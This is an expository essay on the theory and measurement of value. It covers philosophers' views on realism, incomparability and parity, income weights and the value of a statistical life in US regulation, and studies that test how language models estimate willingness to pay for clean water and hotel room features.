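*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey begun in late 2020, which 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited from around the world completed. Of those who answered the question about moral realism, 62.1 per cent accepted it or leaned towards it, 26.1 per cent favoured anti-realism, and 11.8 per cent gave another answer. On a more detailed question, which went to fewer people and let them choose more than one view, constructivism got 20.8 per cent, expressivism 10.6 per cent and error theory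 5.3 per cent.

These figures are about morality, and philosophers may think differently about other kinds of value. Only 43.5 per cent said that aesthetic value is objective. On wellbeing, 53.2 per cent favoured an objective list, compared with 18.6 per cent for desire satisfaction and 12.7 per cent for hedonism or similar views. But that question was about *what* is good for people, and an expressivist can favour an objective list as a way of expressing support for friendship and knowledge. Respondents weren't asked whether facts about personal good are stance-independent, so we can't tell how many philosophers doubt moral facts but accept stance-independent facts about personal good.

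The survey is weak evidence about who is right. Fewer than a quarter of those invited completed it, and Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that philosophers' opinions tend towards the truth.

### Which combinations are consistent

Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still believe that surgery benefits patients, but her reasons for doubt determine what else she must accept if she does.

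| View of morality | View of personal good | Consistent? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Realism | Yes | Has to answer Street's argument about both |
| Realism | It depends on the person's attitudes | Yes | Has to explain why attitudes settle what is good for her but not what is right |
| Anti-realism | Realism, with benefit as a descriptive fact | Yes | That something benefits her may give her no reason to seek it |
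| Anti-realism | Realism, with benefit as a normative fact | Only if the objection to moral facts doesn't apply to personal good | Can't rely on Street's argument or reject all irreducibly normative facts |
| Error theory about categorical reasons | It depends on the person's desires | Yes | Someone who wouldn't care about her future even if informed may have no reason to protect it |
| Error theory about all irreducibly normative facts | Benefit is irreducibly normative, and some things benefit people | No | Has to give up one view or the other |
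| Error theory about all irreducibly normative facts | Benefit is irreducibly normative, and nothing benefits anyone | Yes | Agony is never bad for the person in agony |

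## Whether worth comes in exact amounts that can be compared between people

Quiet may be good for Maya without being worth an exact number of dollars to her. Prices lead us to expect more exactness than there may be. Sayer (2020), in *Economic (e)valuation*, points out that a diner with a restaurant bill of £21.31 owes exactly that. Someone who eats at a friend's house probably owes the friend something too, but it would be absurd to ask whether it is £20 or £22.

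### An extra $500 a year

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Suppose Nina has this choice, and after months of thought neither career seems better for her than the other. Then the law firm adds $500 a year to its offer. The legal career is now slightly better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the musical one. So the two careers weren't equally good. If they had been, any improvement to one would have made it the better option, just as a $20 note and a cent are worth more than a $20 note alone.

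Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it applies to Maya too. Suppose the quiet is neither better nor worse for her than an extra $150 a month to spend on other things. $155 would be better than $150, but it might not be better than the quiet. If so, the quiet isn't worth exactly $150 a month to her, and the same reasoning can rule out $140 and $160.

### Why neither career seems better

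Raz explains this by saying that the careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they aren't equal, and no other comparison holds between them. He thinks some things are incomparable with money because of what it means to value them. For example, most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz doesn't infer that companionship is worth more than any sum, since a person who took the money needn't be acting against reason. He thinks that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being capable of companionship. Even if he's right, this doesn't help with Maya's flat, because tenants weigh quiet against money all the time.

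Extreme cases are also a problem for incomparability. If the alternative to the law were playing the clarinet badly in an underpass, Nina could easily compare the two. The philosopher Ruth Chang builds an argument on such cases. Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in such different ways that it seems wrong to call either more creative or to call them exactly equal. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone hopeless. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor. Chang thinks that one small difference in creativity can't make two artists incomparable if they were comparable before. Applying this at each step back along the line, she infers that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. She concludes that they are *on a par*, a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equal.

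The argument depends on many small steps, which should make us suspicious. Pulling out one hair never seems to make a man bald, but pulling out all of them does. Still, parity fits well with theories that base worth on attitudes. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If full information would leave Nina free to prefer either law or music, an informed-preference theorist can call the careers on a par without supposing anything mysterious about them.

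Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, asks whether these examples are just cases of vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases that counting a man's hairs won't resolve, and "better for Nina" may have them too. On this view, it is indeterminate whether the legal career is better for Nina than the musical one, worse or equally good.

In his main argument for this view, John Broome imagines the lawyer's salary rising gradually. Music is better for Nina at a low salary, and law is better at a high one. Suppose that at some salaries in between, the careers are incomparable, so that it's false that either is better. Since "better" is vague, law presumably doesn't become better at an exact salary, so there must be some salaries at which it is false that music is better but neither true nor false that law is. Broome thinks this is impossible. If it is false that music is better but not false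 that law is, law has the advantage, which he thinks is enough to make it better. He gives up incomparability rather than vagueness, because nobody can deny that there is vagueness.

Critics have found many counterexamples to Broome's principle about having the advantage. But a simpler argument supports his conclusion. We need vagueness anyway to make sense of ordinary words, and we may not need a fourth relation as well.

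Finally, Nina may just not know which career is better, because she can't foresee how either would go. But if she is only ignorant, and her best guess is that the careers are equally good, the extra $500 ought to decide the matter. Someone who favours this explanation can reply that her best guess isn't accurate to within $500 either. It is harder for them to explain what makes law become better at one exact salary. A realist can say that this is a fact we may never discover. But if Nina's own attitudes determine what is good for her, it is difficult to see what in them could fix a figure that she couldn't find however long she reflected.

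| Explanation | How the careers compare | What complete knowledge would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are exactly equal | Show her which |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | Leave it indeterminate, unless she makes "better" more exact |
| Parity | They are on a par | Show her that she may choose either |
| Incomparability | Nothing positive is true of how they compare | Show her that there is no comparison to find |

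Even if worth doesn't come in exact amounts, some choices can still be wrong. Suppose Nina has to pick one of two tickets before a coin toss. The blue ticket gives her law plus $500 a year on heads and music plus $500 a year on tails. The red ticket gives her music on heads and law on tails, without the $500. However the coin lands, the blue ticket's prize isn't better than the red one's. But both tickets give her the same chance of each career, and the blue one also gives her more money. Caspar Hare, who devised this kind of case, concludes that she should take the blue ticket, which seems right.

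Nina could also go wrong by choosing repeatedly. She might take up music, switch to a slightly worse legal job, and then switch to a musical job worse than the one she started with. Each switch looks permissible, but together they leave her worse off. Chang answers that when two options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so give herself a new reason to stay with it. Broome sees nothing irrational in a change of mind as long as Nina disowns her earlier choice, though it would be puzzling for her to endorse both choices at the same time.

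### Vagueness as indecision

Expressivists can explain vagueness too. In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane adapts Gibbard's theory of plans to vague words. He imagines a new worker at a plant that sorts apples by size. A grid on the conveyor belt shows the worker that an apple is 84 mm across, so the worker learns nothing about its size when the supervisor calls it large. The supervisor is proposing that they count apples of that size and above as large, and the worker agrees by adopting the plan.

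An apple of 83 mm is still undecided. The supervisor could call it medium without contradicting anything she has said, but people usually have good reason not to set exact boundaries. For example, a college that set an exact cut-off score before looking at its applications might end up with far too many students. On MacFarlane's account, borderline cases are the ones we haven't decided about, and there is no hidden boundary to discover.

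His theory covers "large" but not "larger", since which of two apples is larger depends only on their sizes. To extend it to worth, we'd have to say that "better for Maya" depends partly on plans, which expressivists already believe. Comparing quiet with $150 means deciding how much sleep matters compared with evenings out, and Maya may have decided only roughly. Her brother's $146 and her friend's $160 are then proposals about where to draw a line. She could adopt either, or leave the question open, without making a mistake. This indecision differs from the partial confidence that gave expressivists so much trouble, because Maya isn't wondering whether something is true.

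### What "$100 to $250" means

Suppose a surveyor reports that the quiet is worth $100 to $250 a month to Maya. This could mean that it is worth an exact sum in that range, but the surveyor doesn't know which. It could also mean that there is no exact sum, only a range in which no figure is definitely too high or too low.

Whether there is an exact sum affects what Maya should do. If there is one and every figure is equally likely, the average is $175, and there is a one-in-three chance that the quiet is worth more than $200. She should take the flat for an extra $160 and refuse it at $190, and investigating further may be worthwhile. If there is no exact sum, it makes no sense to ask how likely the quiet is to be worth more than $200. She can take or refuse the flat at either price without being mistaken, and investigating further won't help.

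A range can also combine uncertainty about the facts with inexactness in the worth itself. Suppose the city might build a bypass that would take most of the lorries away. Quiet would be worth between $20 and $60 a month to Maya with the bypass, and between $150 and $250 without it. A surveyor who reports "$20 to $250" has mixed these up. Maya will learn which range applies when the city decides, but the worth of quiet to her will still be inexact within that range.

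### Storing comparisons instead of amounts

QURI, an organisation that develops software for making estimates, proposes recording how valuable things are relative to each other, because estimates in a single unit lose information. Suppose we estimate that giving an average person $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life. The range is very wide because people's incomes differ and because it is hard to convert money into health. Giving them $5 is then worth between 0.005 and 500 minutes. Someone who saw only these two ranges and treated them as unrelated would conclude that $1 has about a one-in-three chance of being worth more than $5.

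A relative value function avoids this mistake. It is a piece of code that takes two items and returns a probability distribution over the ratio of their values. In QURI's example, $5 is between 4.8 and 5 times as valuable as $1, and a 0.005 per cent chance of death is between 4.9 and 5 times as bad as a 0.001 per cent chance. The ratio between the small risk of death and $1 is much less certain, ranging from 10 to 100,000. One function can store all these comparisons, whereas a list of dollar values stores only comparisons with a dollar.

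This would help Maya, who may have little idea what quiet is worth in money but be fairly sure that a bedroom on the courtyard is worth two or three times as much to her as triple glazing. People who disagree about the dollar figures could still agree about that ratio. QURI also suggests that separate groups could each estimate the items they know best, then link their results through items they have in common.

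A single ratio doesn't work well for things that might be worthless or harmful. Nothing can be three times as good as something with no value, and two harms can have the same ratio as two benefits. QURI therefore also describes a version that stores the possible values of both items together. In either version, the estimator has to choose what "value" means, because the ratio of what Maya would pay for two things may differ from the ratio of the good they would do her.

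The format also assumes that there is an exact ratio to be uncertain about. Suppose the function puts the value of Nina's legal career at between half and twice that of her musical one, with the ratio equally likely to be above or below 1. Adding $500 to the lawyer's salary shifts the distribution up slightly, which makes law more likely than music to be the better career. A program that chooses on that basis will recommend law. That is reasonable if Nina merely doesn't know which career is better, but if the careers are on a par, the program treats an open choice as if it had a right answer. An estimator could avoid this by storing a range of acceptable ratios for each way the facts might turn out, which would let a program leave the choice to Nina.

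### Robbins's challenge and Harsanyi's reply

A city that can afford only one noise barrier has to compare what quiet is worth to different people. In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that such comparisons have no scientific basis. We can observe that one tenant would give up $140 for quiet and another $500, but not that the second gets more satisfaction from it, because nobody can look into two minds and measure both. Robbins accepted that we compare people's satisfactions every day, but he thought that assuming people have similar capacities for satisfaction means adopting an ethical principle.

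In 1938 Robbins illustrated this with a story about a British official in India who tried to explain utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins didn't sympathise with this view, but he could think of no way to prove it wrong.

Maya's utility function shows why people's choices can't settle whether worth can be compared between them. If we multiply the whole formula by ten, her utility becomes 10 × ln(income) in a noisy flat and 10 × ln(income) + 0.5 in a quiet one, but the most she would pay for quiet is still $146, and all her other choices stay the same. So if she felt everything ten times as strongly as her neighbours, we couldn't tell from what she bought.

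But we have evidence besides people's choices. If lorries wake Maya four times a night and her neighbour sleeps through them, we have good reason to think that quiet would do Maya more good. This assumes that the two have similar minds, but we make the same assumption when we conclude that other people feel anything at all. Robbins's argument is strongest against economists who think that worth consists only in preferences, since they have ruled out most of the other evidence.

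John Harsanyi tried to answer Robbins using preferences alone. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. We can have *extended preferences*, which compare living one person's life, with that person's tastes and circumstances, with living another's.
2. People's extended preferences may differ, but the differences have causes, such as genes and upbringing.
3. We can include these causes in the description of each life, so that everyone is comparing the same complete lives.
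4. The same psychological laws apply to everyone, so fully informed people would all have the same extended preferences.
5. We can use these shared preferences to compare how well off different people are.

Broome objects that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is for. Suppose a monk and a trader compare a life in a monastery with a life on the trading floor, and the description of each life includes the upbringing that leads someone to enjoy it. Each of them has still had only one of those upbringings, so each may prefer their own complete life, even if both understand perfectly how they came to have those preferences. Broome concludes that anyone who thinks a person's good consists in satisfying preferences can't consistently weigh one person's good against another's.

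This seems right, but it is a problem for the preference theory, not a reason to think comparisons are impossible. A hedonist can say that Maya's nights are worse than her neighbour's because they contain more discomfort, and an objective list theorist can compare how much sleep and friendship each of them has. These comparisons may be only rough, but that is often enough to decide where to put a noise barrier.

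### Maya's dollars and Omar's

Suppose Omar earns $12,000 a month, four times as much as Maya, and lives on another noisy street. Assume that his utility function is the same as hers and that we can compare the two. Quiet then raises each person's utility by 0.05. The most each would pay is

Maya: 3,000 × (1 − e^(−0.05)) ≈ $146 a month

Omar: 12,000 × (1 − e^(−0.05)) ≈ $585 a month.

If Maya's neighbors are like her and Omar's are like him, a city that decides by willingness to pay will put the barrier on Omar's street, although it would do just as much good on Maya's. Omar would pay more only because each dollar matters less to him.

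We can correct for this with an income weight. When utility is the logarithm of income, one more dollar adds about 1/income to it, which is 1/3,000 for Maya and 1/12,000 for Omar. The ratio is

(1/3,000) ÷ (1/12,000) = 4.

Counting each of Maya's dollars four times gives 4 × $146.31 ≈ $585.25, the same amount Omar would pay. Analysts can set the weight at (reference income ÷ person's income)^ε, where ε describes how quickly extra money loses importance as people get richer. Logarithmic utility corresponds to ε = 1. With ε = 1.4, the figure that US guidance adopted in 2023, Maya's weight relative to Omar's would be 4^1.4, or about 7. Her $146 would then count as much as about $1,020 of his, so the barrier should go on her street.

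Maya's weight depends on the comparison between people that Robbins questioned. If Omar felt everything ten times as strongly as Maya, one more dollar would add 10/12,000 to his utility, and her weight would be 0.4 instead of 4. Analysts who use income weights assume that people with the same income benefit equally from an extra dollar. Nobody has derived this assumption from what people buy, though it may well be the fairest one.

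Leaving the dollars unweighted gives everyone a weight of 1, so it doesn't avoid the problem if the aim is to find out which barrier does more good. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks suggested asking instead whether the people who gain from a policy could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Omar could pay Maya $200 a month for giving up the barrier, and both would prefer that to having it on her street. This test doesn't require comparing their satisfactions. But if Omar never pays, it is hard to see why Maya should care that he could have.

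### The value of a statistical life

Governments also have to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Many use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the reduction. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, give an example. If people will pay $10 on average to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, the VSL is

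$10 ÷ (1/100,000) = $1 million.

In a population of 100,000, such a reduction would prevent one death on average, and people would together pay $1 million for it. Hubbell and Krupnick stress that this $1 million isn't the value of any particular person's life. Economists estimate such figures from surveys and from choices like taking a safer job or buying a safer car. A 2025 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development covered 277 such studies from 49 countries.

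The evidence doesn't determine a single figure, so officials have to pick one. US administrations of both parties have used different values (Carrier Management, 2026). According to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President George W. Bush cut its figure by about 11 per cent between 2004 and 2008.

Governments also have to decide whose figure to use. Suppose Maya would pay $10 for a 1-in-100,000 reduction in risk and Omar would pay $40. Their VSLs would be $1 million and $4 million, and a government that used them would spend four times as much to protect people like Omar as people like Maya. Governments usually apply one average to everybody, here $2.5 million. This works rather like an income weight, since it values Maya's safety at more than she would pay. But it can also work against her, because a rule that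 gave each of them this reduction for $20 would pass on the average benefit of $25, even though Maya would be paying twice what the extra safety is worth to her by her own preferences.

Broome has objected to valuing lives in this way since the 1970s. Suppose a project will kill one of 100,000 people, and each of them would accept $10 to bear the risk. The project seems to cost $1 million in lives. If a list then reveals that Omar is the one who will die, no sum would persuade him to accept, and the cost becomes unlimited. But the list has changed only what people know about the project. A government can reply that it has to decide before there is a list, when everyone faces only a small risk. That is a good reason to ask people what risks they would accept, but it doesn't follow that their answers measure how bad the death will be.

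Broome's example of a river valley shows more clearly how preferences about risk can differ from what is good. A flood is certain to ruin the farmers on one side of the river, and those on the other side will get rich because they have less competition. Flood defences would leave everybody moderately prosperous. Suppose ruin scores 0, prosperity 6 and riches 10, and every farmer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the flood will hit the other side. Without defences, each farmer expects a score of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so they all prefer not to build them. But half of them will be ruined, and the average score will be 5 instead of 6. The farmers needn't be irrational, because Broome assumes that no probability is objectively correct. He thinks a democracy perhaps shouldn't build the defences, but that this doesn't make leaving the valley unprotected the better outcome. A government that adds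 up what people are willing to pay can therefore learn what they want and still be wrong about what would be good for them.

### US guidance in 2026

The main US guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget. A revised version, issued on 9 November 2023, allowed agencies to apply income weights. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) explains that a weighted dollar is meant to represent the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. In 2024, while at the Food and Drug Administration, its author worked on the first income-weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register.

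Researchers know little about how much an extra dollar matters to people with very high or very low incomes, so analysts who use weights stop adjusting them beyond certain thresholds. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth admits that these thresholds are arbitrary, and reports that the choice sometimes noticeably changes the results. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) also discusses problems with data and modelling.

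According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025, but the Office of Management and Budget withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Under that version, which was still in force in 2026, agencies are asked to describe who gains and who loses, but they aren't given income weights.

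The EPA made a larger change on 12 January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced this in an analysis of a rule on gas turbines. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that its earlier methods had often given the public "false precision and confidence". The EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) says that the agency will keep estimating emissions, and will return to dollar values once it is confident enough in the modelling.

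A spokesperson told Carrier Management that declining to put a price on health isn't the same as ignoring it. Officials can, in principle, consider a benefit that has no dollar value. But when an analysis gives costs in dollars and health benefits only in words, readers who compare the totals will tend to treat the benefits as zero. Economists outside the agency have continued to estimate health effects in dollars. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the additional harm from air pollution after the repeal of US standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

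Hubbell, who used to lead the EPA's work on such estimates, and Krupnick reply that the agency had reported ranges and confidence intervals for decades. They also point out that the turbine analysis doesn't quantify the uncertainty in its cost estimates. The cost ranges it gives reflect different assumptions about how quickly companies will build new turbines. Their reply is convincing. Better evidence could show more exactly how many deaths fine particles cause, even if there is no exact figure for what a small reduction in risk is worth. Reporting a range is the honest way to avoid false precision in both cases.

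A range can still be enough to make a decision. A 2024 analysis estimated the health benefits of tighter limits on turbines at $27 million to $92 million a year. Anywhere in that range, the benefits would exceed a cost of $20 million a year and fall short of a cost of $120 million. Officials would need better evidence or some other reason for their decision only if the cost fell within the range, at $60 million for example.

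## Checking a machine's valuations when the true value is unknown

Suppose Maya asks an AI system whether to take the courtyard flat for an extra $200 a month. To advise her, the system needs some idea of what the quiet is worth to her, which it could try to infer from her behaviour using methods known as inverse reinforcement learning. But even complete information about what Maya does, and what she would do in any other situation, could leave the system unable to determine what she values.

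### Why watching Maya isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. One half is a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person values it. The other is a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair fits a person if

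planner(reward function) = what the person does.

The program sees only the right-hand side. Suppose Maya turns down the flat at $200. Several pairs fit.

| What Maya values | How she decides | What to advise |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, at $146 a month | She picks what she values most | Stay |
| Quiet, at $300 a month | She underrates quiet because she doesn't know that lorries wake her | Move |
| The reverse of what she seems to value | She always picks what she values least | Move |
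| Nothing | She follows a fixed list of actions | No advice |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour. They pair the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. Even if the reward function has Maya wanting above all to live over a nightclub, the pair predicts what she does perfectly, so her behaviour can't rule it out. Asking her doesn't solve the problem, because what she says is also behaviour.

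Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't help to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the evidence. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes hardly any extra code, so the pair in which Maya is mostly sensible is barely simpler than the one in which she is perverse and wants the opposite. The fixed list is among the simplest pairs, because every pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and the list contains almost nothing else.

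A realistic pair would need more detail. For the students whose social security numbers affected their bids, it would have to specify how far the digits moved each student's bid and why they affected some products more than others. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but don't prove it, and their results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a pair take little code. But the argument is persuasive, because economists haven't found a short rule for separating preferences from mistakes even for Joe and his cream cake.

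In another of the simplest pairs, whatever Maya does has a value of 1, everything else has a value of 0, and she always chooses the option worth 1. A strict behaviourist could accept that, but the theorem is a problem for anyone who thinks she might be choosing badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result with David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. They call the assumptions a program needs here normative assumptions. Engineers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close. For Maya, this could be

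chance of taking the flat = 1 / (1 + e^(−(worth − price)/50)).

If quiet is worth $300 to her, the chance that she refuses it at $200 is about 12 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent if it's worth $146. After three refusals of similar flats, the program would calculate that the lower figure is about 250 times better supported than the higher one. But if she refused all three because she didn't know about the lorries, the program has counted the same mistake three times.

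Other assumptions might help. A program could treat random digits as irrelevant to what a keyboard is worth, or give extra weight to what calm, well-informed people say about their past mistakes. It could also use the fact that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, although Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these judgements vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. Using these assumptions means adopting a view of what worth is. Trusting Maya's calm and informed judgement is a small version of the informed-preference theory. A realist might also tell the program that unbroken sleep is good for people.

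### Judging answers without an answer key

We could instead ask a machine for valuations and examine its answers. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, readily produce them. Economists who run stated-preference surveys have long had to judge people's valuations without market prices to check them against. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposes applying the tests these economists use to language models.

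Suppose a city asks tenants whether they would vote for a noise barrier at a certain cost. The survey has content validity if it describes the barrier, the payment and the decision clearly and credibly. It has construct validity if the answers change as economic theory predicts (theoretical validity) and agree with other measures of the same value (convergent validity). It has criterion validity if the answers match something closer to the truth, usually what people pay with real money. It is reliable if the city gets the same answers when it repeats the survey. It is incentive compatible if tenants do best by answering truthfully, as people do in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, and consequential if tenants believe their answers could affect what the city does.

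| Test | What it asks of a language model | What it assumes about worth |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the task pose the intended question, and could the model be recalling a published study? | Someone has decided which kind of worth the question is about |
| Theoretical validity | Do the answers respond in the right direction to what should matter, and to nothing else? | Worth follows certain patterns, even if some people's actual preferences don't |
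| Convergent validity | Do different prompts, formats and scoring methods lead to the same conclusion? | Worth doesn't depend on how anyone asks about it |
| Criterion validity | Does what the model says match what it does when it acts? | In the original test on people, real choices show worth, as the actual-preference view holds |
| Reliability | Are the results stable across repeated runs and new versions? | Worth is fairly steady, though it may be a range |
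| Incentive compatibility | Does the set-up reward telling users what they want to hear? | There is a sincere answer to give, which expressivists can also accept |
| Consequentiality | Does the model behave differently when the stakes seem real? | The answer to rely on is the one given when it matters, on any view |

Alexander and Kling think theoretical validity carries over best to models, because it needs only predictions about what should change an answer. Criterion validity, incentive compatibility and consequentiality are harder to apply, since a model never pays the tax or lives beside the river. Researchers could still tell the model that someone will act on its answers and check whether the answers change.

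### A referendum on clean water

Alexander and Kling tried the approach with a published survey of households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Respondents had voted on policies that would improve the ecological condition of local and regional waters in return for an annual household tax for five years. The survey rated water on six levels, from natural (Level 1) to extremely degraded (Level 6).

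They gave the survey to six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but told each model that it was advising a family of four. They chose this role because an adviser who recommends paying less for a larger improvement has made a mistake, whereas a person who would pay less might be confused. On the simplest actual-preference view, though, a good adviser would report the family's preferences even if they were odd. Calling the recommendation a mistake assumes that cleaner water can't make the family worse off, whatever its members prefer.

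Nine scenarios combined three improvements with three regions. A policy could raise all the water by one level, or bring everything below Level 3 up to Level 3, or bring everything below Level 2 up to Level 2. It could cover the family's own watershed, another of the same size elsewhere, or the whole study region, which was about 25 times larger and included their home. Alexander and Kling used ten taxes between $20 and $3,000 a year and household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000, and asked each question ten times:

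9 scenarios × 10 taxes × 3 incomes × 6 models × 10 repetitions = 16,200 votes.

Their main measure of WTP was the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes. They also fitted a curve to the votes:

share voting yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α − β × tax))).

Here α measures support when the tax is zero and β measures how quickly support falls as the tax rises. Half the votes are yes when α = β × tax, so WTP is α/β. If β is zero, the curve is flat and WTP is undefined.

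For some models the demand curve was nearly flat. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a family earning $75,000. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 per cent of the time at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the price when the watershed was distant, but voted yes at almost any price when it was the family's own. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, produced clear demand curves, with yes votes falling to 0 and 8 per cent respectively at $3,000. A general tendency to say yes might explain the flat curves. The prompt always listed "No" first, and Alexander and Kling haven't yet tried reversing the order.

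Scope tests check whether people or models value more of a good thing at least as highly as less of it. The answers about oil-soaked birds hardly did. Bringing all the water up to Level 2 achieves everything that bringing it up to Level 3 does and more, and the models valued it less only once, which could easily be chance. They also valued the distant watershed below the family's own in all 33 comparisons that Alexander and Kling could score. But a model that votes yes at every price can't fail these tests, because it has no measurable willingness to pay to compare.

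A more revealing test compared the value of cleaning up the family's own watershed with the value of cleaning up the whole region. The region contains the watershed, so cleaning up the region should be worth at least as much. The two newest models passed every scored comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight. Only one of the failures was statistically significant on the fitted curves. For a family earning $35,000, Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued raising local water to Level 3 at $1,620 a year, and doing the same for the entire region at $919.

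The human averages are also in the wrong order. People valued a one-level improvement at $316 a year in their own watershed and $300 across the region, and they also valued the other two improvements more in their own watershed. The differences are small compared with the margins of error, and the comparison is only rough because people's own watersheds vary in size. But a model that copied the human averages exactly would technically fail the test. There is reason to want such a model if worth is whatever people actually prefer, and reason to want one that passes if worth depends on informed and coherent preferences.

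WTP should also rise with income, and it never fell in 69 comparisons. The newest models' WTP rose faster than people's does. Between $35,000 and $75,000, their income elasticity, the percentage change in WTP for each 1% change in income, was between 1.0 and 2.2. Studies of people usually find elasticities well below 1. Maya's logarithmic formula gives exactly 1, because it makes her WTP a fixed share of her income, so an elasticity of 1 isn't necessarily a sign of bad reasoning. An elasticity of 2.2 is harder to defend, because it means that doubling a family's income would make clean water worth more than four and a half times as much to them.

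The newest models' amounts were also high. At an income of $75,000, about the human average, Claude Sonnet 5's fitted values averaged about four times the human means, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times. If worth is what people actually prefer, these are large errors. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the models' amounts reflected information the households lacked, though a defender of informed preferences could still say that households underrate clean water.

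In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models for the highest tax a family earning $100,000 should accept. Claude Haiku 4.5's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, yet when later asked about a poorer family, it voted for a $3,000 tax every time. GPT-4o mini's median answers ranged from $400 to $1,200. Letting the models reason before answering multiplied Claude Haiku 4.5's figures by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. Some disagreement between question formats is harmless if worth is only a range, but no family can sensibly follow advice to pay at most $1,650 and also to vote for a $3,000 tax.

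Alexander and Kling stress that passing these tests shows that answers are coherent, not that they are correct. Suppose a simple program sets the value of bringing local water up to Level 3 at 1 per cent of income and up to Level 2 at 2 per cent, halves both for a distant watershed, and adds a tenth for the whole region. It would pass every theoretical test, and so would a copy that multiplied all the amounts by ten. To choose between the two, a realist would need evidence about how much good clean water does the family. For an expressivist, each program gives a coherent set of plans, and preferring one means taking a stance on how much the water matters.

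### What a hotel room's features are worth

Researchers can also infer WTP from a model's choices. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel on behalf of a user, for 240 pairs of rooms. Prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, and the rooms also differed in their view, floor and other features. The researchers then fitted a formula that scores each room and makes the higher-scoring one more likely to be the choice:

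score = a × club access + b × harbour view + … + p × price.

Here *p* is negative because a higher price makes a room less attractive. A feature with coefficient *a* raises the score as much as a price cut of −a/p, so its WTP is −a/p. GPT-4o's coefficients were about 7.44 for club access and −0.00552 per Hong Kong dollar, which makes club access worth about HK$1,349 a night. The human figures below come from a 2015 study of hotel guests.

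| Feature (value in HK$) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models put a lower value on the view than people did, and a higher value on club access and refunds. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures for a sense of scale, not as the correct answers. That is wise because guests who now travel with their own data plans may care less about borrowing a smartphone than guests did in 2015. Four smaller models didn't give usable results. Some chose whichever room was listed first, and some appeared to favor higher prices.

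The amounts changed greatly when the researchers described the user. Three examples in which the user had chosen the more expensive room multiplied the value of club access by 6 to 10. If worth depends on actual preferences, a person's past choices are evidence of it, but three choices hardly justify such a large change. When told the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the cheaper room every time.

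Gemini 3.1 Pro's valuation of club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562 a night for a business traveller whose company was paying. The rise is partly reasonable, because the traveller gives up nothing when the price goes up, so there is no amount of her own money to estimate. But when the researchers also added three expensive past choices, a higher price in itself made the model more likely to choose an option, which fails the simplest test of theoretical validity.

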